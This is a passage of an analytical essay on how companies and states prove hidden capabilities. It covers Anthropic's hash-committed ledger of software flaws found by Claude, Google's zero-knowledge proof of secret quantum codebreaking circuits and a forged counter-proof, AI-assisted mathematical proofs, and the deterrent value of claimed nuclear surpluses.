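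They therefore published hashes of documents describing some of these flaws, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. One hash covers a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that runs several isolated virtual computers on one real machine. Carlini and colleagues wrote that an attacker inside one of the virtual computers could corrupt the real machine's memory, but they did not name the program. Outsiders could not yet check this claim, but they could check a few flaws that developers had already patched, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

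Anthropic later put its commitments into a public ledger. The counts on the accompanying dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) include flaws found by other Claude models as well as by Mythos Preview.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
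| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed. If that rate held for all the candidates, about 35,800 would be real flaws, but the firms have reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to the ones that look most serious. The confirmed findings also include some flaws that somebody had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside review. The company considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although patches take a long time to appear.

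The ledger had 7,349 entries on the same date. Before Anthropic reports a flaw, its entry shows only the hash and a commitment date. After the report, the entry also shows how serious the flaw is, and once the disclosure period ends, it names the software and the type of flaw. If Anthropic withdraws a commitment, the hash stays in the ledger with a mark against it. This makes it harder to commit to many guesses and quietly drop the wrong ones.

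The commitment dates are weaker evidence than they look. They come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic says a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider can be sure only that the document existed by the time they saw the hash. The 135-day limit starts only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so a commitment to an unreported flaw has no deadline.

A hash doesn't show whether a document is true. Anthropic could have hashed a worthless document, and the result would have looked just like the hash of one describing a serious flaw. Until Anthropic reveals the document, readers have only a promise that will be easy to check later. Suppose a company gains 10 from being believed today and would lose 15 if its documents turned out to be worthless. If it counts that later loss in full, it will not bluff. If it thinks there is only a one-half chance that anyone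 will still care by then, the expected loss is 7.5 and the bluff is worthwhile. A document revealed after several months does little to make a threat credible in a crisis that will be over within a week.

Opening a commitment proves that the flaw is real, but not that an AI model found it. A company could buy a few impressive flaws from human researchers and credit them to its model. That explanation is much less plausible for thousands of confirmed flaws. The 5,087 reports also cover 680 separate projects, whose maintainers have no obvious reason to support a false claim.

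### Zero-knowledge proofs and Google's secret circuits

A zero-knowledge proof lets an actor prove a claim now without giving up the secret behind it, which a hash commitment can't do. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they are different colours without telling him which is which. The friend puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to her again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. So 20 correct answers give her friend strong evidence that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

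In March 2026 Google's Quantum AI group used a zero-knowledge proof to support a claim about codebreaking. Bitcoin, Ethereum and many other systems rely on elliptic-curve cryptography. A user's private key is a secret number, and anyone who could calculate it from the public key could forge the user's signature. That calculation would take ordinary computers impossibly long, but a large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could do it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

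A quantum circuit is the sequence of elementary operations a quantum computer carries out. Its size depends mainly on the number of logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of memory, and the number of Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) claimed to have two circuits for the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The lowest previously published gate count was about 200 million.

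The group had published the details of its earlier attacks on encryption, but this time it kept the circuits secret because it thought they might soon help real attackers. It still wanted people to know how small the attack had become, so that they would switch in time to post-quantum cryptography, which quantum computers are not expected to break. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, add that an unsupported estimate could itself damage a cryptocurrency, because the currency's value depends on public confidence. They had been in contact with the American government before publishing, and urged other research teams to use the same method.

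The proof covers only the most computationally demanding step of the attack, adding two points on the elliptic curve. For the version with fewer qubits, Google claims in the proof to have a circuit that adds points correctly in 9,024 tests, with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The full attack needs 28 such additions, each with a further 196,608 gates for looking up values in a table. The total is 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates, within the 90 million Google claimed.

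Google wrote a program that reads the secret circuit, publishes its hash, runs the tests and counts the gates. Google ran the program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that produces a short proof that a program ran correctly on a hidden input. Anyone can read the program and check the proof without seeing the circuit.

The program derives the test inputs from the circuit itself, so Google could not choose ones that its circuit would pass. If a circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99^9024, or roughly 1 in 2^130. But a circuit that fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs would pass about once in 8,300 attempts, and its designer could keep making trivial changes to the file, each producing a new set of tests, until it passed. That possibility does not undermine Google's claim, because Shor's algorithm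 tolerates a small share of wrong answers.

Other parts of the announcement rest on ordinary scientific argument. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a private key in about nine minutes if it had done the first half of the calculation in advance. That estimate depends on hardware assumptions that the proof does not cover. The final proof also relies on elliptic curves, so, as the researchers point out, someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge it.

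### The forged proof

Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits, in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, published its own proof of a circuit that appeared to beat both of Google's, with a claimed 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The proof relied on mistakes the firm had found in the program that checked the circuits, not on an advance in quantum computing.

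To save time, the program did not check that each operation in the secret file had a valid code number. Trail of Bits chose invalid numbers that made the program carry out a Toffoli gate but skip the instruction that counted it. The circuit actually used almost 6 million of these gates. The program also let a circuit use the same qubit as both the input and the output of an operation, which could erase the qubit. This allowed the firm to build a much simpler circuit, but a real quantum computer cannot erase a qubit in the middle of such a calculation, because every step has to be reversible.

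A circuit with no Toffoli gates would have made any expert suspicious. But the firm could have claimed any number, including one just below Google's, and the proof would have passed the same check. Until somebody found these mistakes, anyone who trusted the proof was unknowingly relying on the quality of Google's code. Trail of Bits argues that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers, rather than eliminating it.

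Google corrected the program, and a note to the revised paper of 15 April by Babbush and colleagues records the change. The circuits did not change, and the scientific claims stood. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published the checking program with good documentation. If a government offered a proof but kept the checking program secret, a rival would have much less reason to believe the proof.

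### How much the announcement gave away

On 1 June, about two months after the announcement, Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the improvement, congratulated a French researcher, Schrottenloher, on matching it. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes circuits that need about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's but 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher published the full design and the code.

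A public contest, described in *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), went further. More than a hundred participants, working with AI agents, tried to get the lowest score, calculated as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best circuit for adding points used 1,151 qubits and about 1.3 million Toffoli gates. Its score was less than half of Google's, though the comparison is not exact because the contest set a slightly easier task. A version adapted to the full attack needed 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates, both still below Google's figures, and gave the right answer for 99.8 per cent of 100,000 random inputs.

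*How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites a later paper by Initio Intelligence that claims 24.9 to 28.2 million Toffoli gates for the full attack, compared with Google's 70 to 90 million. In less than a year, outsiders had apparently improved substantially on the design that Google wanted to keep secret.

In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) writes that his team had not expected the secret to last the year. A few months before the announcement, the team had published a more compact way to multiply in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of adding points on an elliptic curve. Schrottenloher read the earlier papers and made the connection.

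The secret might therefore have come out without any announcement. But Gidney also thinks that announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, and he describes one public contest as a direct consequence of his team's paper. He adds that knowing a solution exists can greatly help people find it. Suppose a much better circuit would be worth 3 to a research group, searching for it would take effort worth 1, and the group would find it if it existed. If the group thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that such a circuit exists, its expected gain is 0.6, which is less than the effort, so it does not start. Once Google proves that one exists, the expected gain rises to 3 and the search becomes worthwhile.

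Google's figures also narrowed the search. A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement it proves, but that statement can be informative. Trail of Bits pointed out that one well-known way of adding points needs about 512 extra qubits to keep the calculation reversible, so a circuit that used this method and was as small as Google's would have to avoid needing them. Babbush and colleagues admitted that the paper also revealed the overall structure of the attack, but expected this to help nobody because other recent work used the same structure. Schrottenloher used it too, and could concentrate on the multiplication.

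The timing fits the view that the announcement helped. Gidney had found the improvement about a year before he wrote his post, and nobody outside Google matched it until two months after the announcement. But outsiders had been able to read the paper on multiplication for only a few months, and other researchers were already working on the problem. Trail of Bits mentions a preprint by Han Luo and colleagues on saving qubits in the same calculation, which appeared days after Google's paper, too soon to be a response. The announcement probably brought the reproduction forward, but the evidence does not show by how much.

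Gidney concludes that researchers should publish openly because such proofs have negligible benefits. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, agrees and argues that security teams can rely on the open circuits in a way they could not rely on Google's claim. This argument is strong where many outsiders have the skills and the published literature to repeat the work, but much weaker for a capability that few others could build, such as the American system for tracking submarines.

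Gidney's other worry, which applies to governments and criminals more than to researchers, is that a proof reveals who has the secret, even though it doesn't reveal the secret itself, and somebody might use force to get it. Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, was reminded of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need and did not publish the result. If they had been able to publish a proof that the amount was small, Germany would have learned that a bomb was feasible, even without seeing the calculation.

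Complete silence can also reveal a hidden capability. Realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”* quotes Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, one of Google's co-authors, saying that a blackout in academic publications "would be a tell-tale sign". That inference works only in fields where people normally publish.

### Mathematical results from models that outsiders cannot use

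An actor can also demonstrate a capability by publishing something that is easy to check but would be very hard to produce without that capability. A rival can then check the result at leisure instead of watching an event. For example, a company can publish a mathematical proof without giving anyone access to the model that helped write it.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), he had also tried producing a written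 version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. This mattered because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but not that the theorem is the one people care about. The volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib.

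Dozens of people compiled the code themselves. The volunteers also ran the proof through several checking programs, some written by third parties in different programming languages. They used an exported copy, which could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. Google's proof had depended on a single program written by the people making the claim, and a mistake in that program was enough to let a forgery through. To forge the Lean proof, someone would have to get it past several independently written programs.

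Alpöge had a reason to exaggerate, since Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before. He called the timing "horrible" and denied that it had anything to do with the share price, but people could accept the theorem without believing him.

The certification does not cover how the mathematician found the proof. International Business Times noted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* that he did not say which version of Claude he had used. In August Anthropic had credited an unreleased version with an earlier result about the same mathematical function, so he may have used an internal model in the autumn. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

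It is also unclear how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He had started from a 1969 proof of a similar result in a simpler setting, and needed to replace a step that does not work with whole numbers. The replacement was a long chain of mathematical transformations, and press accounts differ on who found it. In Freedom Bunker's account of his note, Alpöge chose the setting and Claude supplied the chain. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert on the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them might make no sense.

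A company could even hire a brilliant mathematician and credit the result to its model. This is not absurd, since the newsletter Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still examining it. If it is correct, a proof of the hypothesis would not by itself show that its author had used an exceptional machine.

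The length of Alpöge's proof is harder to explain without AI. Understanding AI estimates that its 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code humans have ever written. Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* reports that the work took about six weeks. Anyone can confirm the length, but the six-week figure depends on Alpöge's account and a timeline he says Claude compiled. A published proof also does not show how much computing power the search used, or how many similar problems the model failed to solve.

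OpenAI offered a broader demonstration in October 2026 with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. A large collection is better evidence of general mathematical ability than one famous theorem, because luck or one gifted person's help is less likely to explain it. But OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and Engadget, in *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, noted that confirming them could take some time. Readers also need to know how many problems the model attempted, because a model that solves 700 of 1,000 problems is far more reliable than one that solves 700 of 100,000.

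Even a reliable mathematical ability may not extend to other tasks. Understanding AI suggests that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposite view and compared Alpöge's announcement to a private company saying it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Both accept that the proof is correct, but they disagree about what mathematical ability implies about general ability, which a proof checker cannot settle. A government trying to judge whether an unreleased model could design a weapon or run a cyber attack would learn little from either company's theorems.

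Published results can also help competitors. Alpöge wrote that earlier work by OpenAI had shown him that another famous problem, on the equations of fluid flow, "was going to fall". Gidney described this effect, in which someone else's success shows that a problem is worth attempting.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What is proved | What leaks | What can be forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead | The object matches the reference | That it matches, but not the design | The reference itself, if the inspector cannot establish where it came from |
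| Hash commitment | The document existed unaltered by the time others saw the hash | The number and timing of commitments, then the whole document when it is opened | The content, until the document is opened |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated fact about something hidden, such as the size of a circuit | The stated fact, that the thing is possible, and who has it | The whole claim, if the checking program has a mistake |
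| Checkable output | Somebody was able to produce the result | The result, and that it is possible | The credit for it, the cost and the rate of failure |

An actor can combine these methods to cover some of the gaps. A company that wanted to show what an internal model could do might publish a hash of the model file, commit to releasing every answer, and then take problems chosen by outsiders. The outsiders would know the failure rate and could later confirm that the company had not switched model files. They would still need a way to verify that the model had produced the answers without human help.

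All of these methods hide how a capability works, which protects it only if a rival has to know how it works to counter it. A proof that North Korea's missiles had flaws would have helped its engineers less than a description of the flaws. But a government that learns somebody is reading its messages can change all its ciphers without knowing which one is broken.

Google's secret was the same kind of secret as the broken cipher. Post-quantum cryptography protects against Shor's algorithm however efficient the attacker's circuit is, so people could adopt it in response to Google's proof without seeing the circuit. Google wanted them to, but an intelligence agency that hoped to use such a circuit would not, and would have had good reason to publish nothing.

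## Whether claims of surplus weapons add to deterrence

A surplus stockpile consists of weapons beyond those needed to inflict the damage thought sufficient to deter an attack. A government can easily claim to have one, because even a rival that can count its missile silos usually can't count the warheads in a bunker. But if the government can already destroy what its rival values, the rival has no obvious reason to care about the claim.

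Bernard Brodie, one of the first strategists to write about nuclear weapons, argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that if 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy a country's economy, it would hardly matter that one side had 6,000 and the other 2,000. Kenneth Waltz later argued that a state needs only a second-strike force, and that comparing the sizes of two arsenals means little once both sides have such a force. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), Robert Jervis criticised American planners for treating nuclear weapons like tanks or aircraft, where the side with more can expect to win.

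Preble and Ruiz (2026) restate this sufficiency view for the present American debate in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*. They argue that weapons beyond a survivable retaliatory force make a state less safe, because a rival may see them as preparation for attack and build countermeasures. If they are right, claiming to have surplus weapons makes a state less safe when its rival believes the claim and achieves nothing otherwise.

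### How much is enough

In November 1962 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, told President Kennedy that the ability to destroy about 25 per cent of the Soviet population and more than two thirds of Soviet industry should be enough to deter a deliberate nuclear attack. He later calculated what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to Soviet cities. The Natural Resources Defense Council reproduces his results in *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, and the last column here is calculated from his estimates of deaths with limited shelter.

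| Warheads delivered | Population killed, limited shelter | Population killed, nationwide shelters | Industry destroyed | Deaths per additional warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 7% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 19% | 13% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 28% | 21% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 39% | 31% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 45% | 36% | 79% | 37,500 |
| 1,600 | 49% | 39% | 80% | 22,500 |

With limited shelter, 400 warheads would have met McNamara's standard. Another 400 would have destroyed only three percentage points more of Soviet industry. Later warheads add less damage because an attacker hits the largest cities first. McNamara noted that after about 850 warheads the Americans would be attacking towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

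The table doesn't give a single sufficient number, however. If the Soviets had built shelters across the country, 400 warheads would have killed 21 per cent of the population, and the Americans would have needed more to reach 25 per cent. The standard also changed. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on American strategy in the 1960s, officials settled on killing 20 to 25 per cent of the population and destroying half of industry. In a separate set of estimates, which McNamara used in 1968, 200 warheads would have killed 21 per cent of the population and destroyed 72 per cent of industry, enough to meet that standard.

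Two former Pentagon officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, described the standard as a judgement that McNamara made as defence secretary and that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. It was an American judgement about what Soviet leaders would find intolerable. The loss of Moscow alone might have deterred those leaders, or a future leader might have accepted more damage than McNamara thought possible.

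### Weapons owned and weapons that survive

McNamara's table counts the warheads that reach their targets, not all those a state owns. If an enemy strikes first, it will destroy many warheads on the ground. Suppose deterrence needs 200 surviving weapons, and a state that owns 1,000 claims to have another 500.

| Share destroyed by the first strike | Survivors from 1,000 | Survivors from 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
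| 70% | 300 | 450 |
| 85% | 150 | 225 |

If the attack destroys 70 per cent of the weapons, the 300 that survive are already enough, and the claim adds nothing. If it destroys 85 per cent, only 150 of the original weapons survive, and the extra 500 would bring the total to 225. The claim then matters if the rival thinks it is likely enough to be true. With the payoffs used earlier for attacking a neighbour that might be armed, a perceived chance of just over 25 per cent that the extra weapons exist would be enough to deter the attack.

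A state worried about an 85 per cent loss could instead protect its weapons a little better, so that an attack destroyed only 80 per cent and left the necessary 200. Without better protection, it would need about 1,333 weapons for 200 to survive. Protection that the rival can see, such as submarines at sea, may also be easier to believe than a claim about a bunker.

The example assumes that the attack destroys the same share of the extra weapons as of the others. More of a secret reserve could survive, because an attacker can't aim at a site it doesn't know about. If all 500 survived, the state would have 650 weapons left. But the reserve could also add much less than the example assumes, because warheads are little use for retaliation without missiles or aircraft to carry them, and a single bomb could destroy hundreds of them in one storage site. A rival should therefore ask where the claimed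 weapons are and how the state would deliver them, as well as how many there are.

According to *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, the United States had over 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. With the missiles it sent to Cuba, the Soviet Union could in theory have destroyed 80 to 85 per cent of American strategic weapons in a first strike. If that strike had destroyed the same share of warheads, at least 900 would have survived, more than twice the 400 that met McNamara's standard. An American claim to another 1,000 hidden warheads would not have changed whether the United States could retaliate.

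A state may need more weapons to deter two enemies than one. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission on America's strategic posture concluded that deterring both Russia and China required a nuclear force that was larger, different in composition, or both. Suppose the state in the example needs 200 surviving weapons for each of two rivals that might act together. With a 70 per cent loss, 1,000 weapons leave 300, 100 too few, but 1,500 leave 450. The extra weapons are then no longer a surplus, although the state might again do better to protect the ones it has.

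### The argument for superiority

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who sat on that commission, gives another reason for wanting more weapons. He argues that a superior arsenal can reduce a state's own losses in a nuclear war, and that this strengthens its leaders' resolve in a crisis.

The argument that surplus weapons add to deterrence relies on counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. The number of weapons needed depends on how many targets the enemy has, so the benefit of extra weapons does not level off as it does in McNamara's figures. When the Natural Resources Defense Council modelled an American attack on Russia's nuclear forces, it used 1,289 warheads, 720 of them against missile silos. A force that could destroy every large Russian city might be far too small for that attack.

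Kroenig treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in which each side raises the risk of war until one backs down. A state should accept a risk up to about the value of what is at stake divided by what it would lose in the war. For example, in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, prepared for the 1968 budget, McNamara estimated that a Soviet attack on military and urban targets in 1971 could kill 30 to 45 per cent of Americans, while the Soviet reply to an American first strike would kill 28 per cent. If a president valued the dispute as highly as the lives of 1 per cent of the population, the highest risk he should accept would rise from 2.2 per cent (1/45, using the higher estimate) to 3.6 per cent (1/28) if the United States struck first.

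A leader might refuse to run a serious risk of losing even 28 per cent of the population, although losing 45 per cent is, as the calculation assumes, considerably worse. Charles Glaser, another specialist in nuclear strategy, makes a similar objection in an H-Diplo roundtable on Kroenig's book. He argues that comparing how many people and cities each side would lose does not overturn the standard view of superiority when both sides can destroy each other. McNamara himself rejected an attempt to keep American deaths very low against the heaviest possible Soviet attack, because it would be very expensive and the Soviets could probably defeat it by adding to their forces.

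Other supporters of counterforce doubt that second-strike forces are as safe as the sufficiency view assumes, and Green and Long's work on tracking Soviet submarines supports that doubt. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States was close to being able to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces in a first strike, though they acknowledged that this could frighten a rival into rash action. By 2020 they were arguing that states have good reasons to compete for nuclear advantages.

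Preble and Ruiz answer that superiority theorists confuse deterrence with compellence, which means using threats to make a rival change what it is doing. Their own argument covers only deterring a nuclear attack on a state's homeland, but the United States also promises to defend allies. A president who would certainly retaliate for the destruction of Boston might not risk Boston to save Berlin. If superiority deters at all, it is most likely to do so when protecting allies, where the rival doubts American resolve rather than American weapons.

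Even if Kroenig is right, his argument gives only limited support to the idea that unverified claims deter. Real weapons that reduce a state's losses give its leaders a reason to hold firm, whether or not the rival knows about them. Leaders who know the weapons are invented gain no such reason, so a false claim could work only by persuading the rival either that the claimant would now hold firm or that it could destroy more of the rival's forces.

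### What the crisis data show

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) tested his theory on 52 observations of a nuclear-armed state facing a nuclear-armed opponent, drawn from 20 crises. Controlling for conventional strength, second-strike forces and the stakes, he found that states with larger nuclear arsenals than their opponents were significantly more likely to achieve their goals.

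Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about coercive threats in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same journal issue. They argue that a threat works best when the challenger could seize what it wants by force, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory intact, and using them would have severe consequences for the challenger. The paper's dataset contains 210 threats in which a state, with or without nuclear weapons, demanded that another change the status quo.

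*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, reports that threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded just ten times. States without nuclear weapons made many of the 210 threats, so the success rate for nuclear-armed states was higher than ten in 210. The more useful finding is that nuclear-armed states still did worse than states without nuclear weapons.

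The studies reach different results partly because they count different things. Kroenig looked only at confrontations between nuclear-armed states and asked which states achieved their goals, including preserving the status quo. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at demands for change, many of them against states that could not reply with nuclear weapons. Both results could be correct if nuclear superiority helps a state resist demands but not impose them.

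They also disagreed about each other's data. In an online exchange, Kroenig objected that the dataset of threats gave "bizarre" results, because conventional military power and the stakes did little to predict who won. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that bargaining theory predicts this. Both sides can see an army's size before the crisis, so they take it into account when deciding what to demand and whether to resist. Information they learn during the crisis then has more effect on who wins.

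This is a good defence of the dataset, but it weakens the conclusion about nuclear weapons. Governments also usually know before a crisis whether a rival has nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state might demand more because it is strong, and fail as often as a weaker state that demands less. Its success rate would then show no advantage, even if it had won better terms because of its weapons.

In a sample of 20 crises, reclassifying a few outcomes can change the result. Kroenig counts the Cuban missile crisis as a victory for the United States, which had the larger arsenal and got the Soviet missiles removed. But Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Preble and Ruiz accuse superiority theorists of leaving out such concessions.

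Higgins reanalysed Kroenig's data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that his result did not hold under other reasonable choices of coding and statistical model. Higgins found too little evidence to link superiority to success in crises, and pointed instead to an assured second-strike capability. This is direct evidence against relying on Kroenig's estimate, but there are too few cases to show that superiority has no effect.

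Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both sides of the debate have paid too little attention to which crises occur. A state that can see it is outmatched will usually avoid the confrontation. The pairs that enter a crisis tend to be evenly matched in capability and commitment, so the outcome depends on how they signal during it. If that is right, the main effect of superiority could be to prevent disputes that never appear in either dataset.

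More recent work treats nuclear superiority as useful only in certain kinds of crisis. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that different nuclear crises follow different logics, which would explain why findings vary with the cases studied and how they are coded. *Threading the Needle* (2025) finds an advantage for states that are conventionally weak but far ahead of their challenger in nuclear weapons. Even these states often make escalatory threats as a last resort, not because superiority emboldens them.

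None of this research directly tests whether claiming surplus weapons adds to deterrence. Kroenig measures superiority by the size of each side's arsenal, but a rival responds to the arsenal it thinks the other side has. For the years of the missile gap scare, a dataset built from the real totals would show Soviet inferiority but miss the American belief in a Soviet lead, which Khrushchev was trying to exploit. A proper test would need to use each government's estimates of its rival's arsenal at the time and separate out the cases in which those estimates rested on an unverified claim.

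### Hidden reserves and worst-case planning

An unverified surplus can affect a rival's plans even without deterring it. A defence planner who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other side has 500 extra warheads can't prepare for the average of 100, because if the surplus exists, it is 500. A cautious planner will want forces that can cope with all 500.

A secret reserve threatens the other side's deterrent more as arsenals shrink. Suppose each side needs 200 surviving weapons to deter an attack, and each attacking warhead destroys half a weapon on average. If both sides have 4,000 weapons, a first strike using all of them leaves the other side with 2,000, or 1,950 if the attacker has a secret reserve of 100. If a treaty has cut both sides to 400, the same kind of strike leaves 200, but a secret reserve of 100 reduces that to 150, and the other side no longer has a deterrent. A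 boast about hidden weapons might therefore do little harm when arsenals are large but make deep cuts impossible.

McNamara planned this way in a memorandum to President Johnson. He considered a worst case in which the Soviets had both an extensive missile defence and accurate missiles that each carried several separately aimed warheads, although the Americans had seen no Soviet programme for such missiles. He called this case unlikely but possible in the early 1970s, and the forces he recommended included new submarine missiles and devices to help American warheads get past defences.

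He saw no need yet to commit to one further safeguard, building ten more missile submarines at a cost of $2.4 billion over five years. He also recognised that the Soviets were probably doing the same sort of planning. They seemed to view American forces as a possible first-strike threat, just as the Americans viewed theirs, and had started putting smaller missiles in hardened and dispersed silos.

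In a speech the following year, *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) acknowledged that the United States had built more missiles than it turned out to need because in 1961 it could not be sure how many the Soviets would build. With better information about Soviet plans, it could have built a smaller arsenal. A government that exaggerates its stockpile misleads its rival, and may then face the weapons the rival buys in response.

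### Why states publish their totals

Some nuclear-armed states publish the size of their stockpiles to limit these fears. In May 2010, at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Obama administration announced that the United States had 5,113 warheads as of September 2009. It also released historical totals, which showed a peak of 31,255 in 1967. The administration wanted to show other countries that the United States was disarming, and to encourage other nuclear powers to be as open.

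The practice has been irregular since then. The first Trump administration released a total of 3,822 for September 2017 but refused to declassify the next one. In October 2021 the Biden administration filled in the missing years and gave a total of 3,750 for September 2020. It then withheld newer figures until July 2024, when it announced 3,748 for September 2023. These totals exclude retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

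The United States kept its warhead totals secret for the years after 2017, and by 2020 it had cut its stockpile by 72 warheads. Nobody outside the government could have known this at the time, and a suspicious rival could have imagined an increase. The secrecy therefore created some of the doubt that a claim of surplus weapons would create, although the United States had made no such claim.

In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, an independent group that tracks nuclear arsenals, estimated the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,930 were in storage. It put the Russian stockpile at about 4,300 and the Chinese at about 600. Neither Russia nor China publishes a total. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, covered deployed weapons but not warheads in storage, and it expired in February 2026. A hidden reserve would be easiest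 to keep among stored warheads.

A published total does not prove how many weapons a government has, because the government could leave out a secret reserve. An adversary may therefore dismiss the number as an unverified claim. A false total is harder to maintain when it has to agree with other records. If a government publishes annual totals, dismantlement figures and a history of its production of bomb material, analysts can look for contradictions, and thousands of officials would have to keep to the same false story.

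Even honest records leave room for doubt. In 1996 the US Energy Department published *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*, which set out how much plutonium the government had made, acquired and used. Recorded and measured stocks differed by about 2.8 tonnes. Most of this probably reflects poor early measurements and material lost in waste, but 2.8 tonnes would be enough for 700 warheads at 4 kilograms each. A rival could not use the accounts alone to rule out an American reserve of that size.

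### Stockpiles that perish

A nuclear warhead can remain usable for decades if its owner maintains it, but an undisclosed software flaw may become useless if somebody else finds it and the software's developers fix it. The owner of a stockpile of such flaws may not notice the loss until an attack fails, so it has a reason to hold, and perhaps claim, far more than it needs today.

The best-known measurements come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation. They studied more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws, dating from 2002 to 2016. On average, a flaw remained publicly unknown for 6.9 years after its first discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter more than about 9.5. In a typical stockpile, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws within a year.

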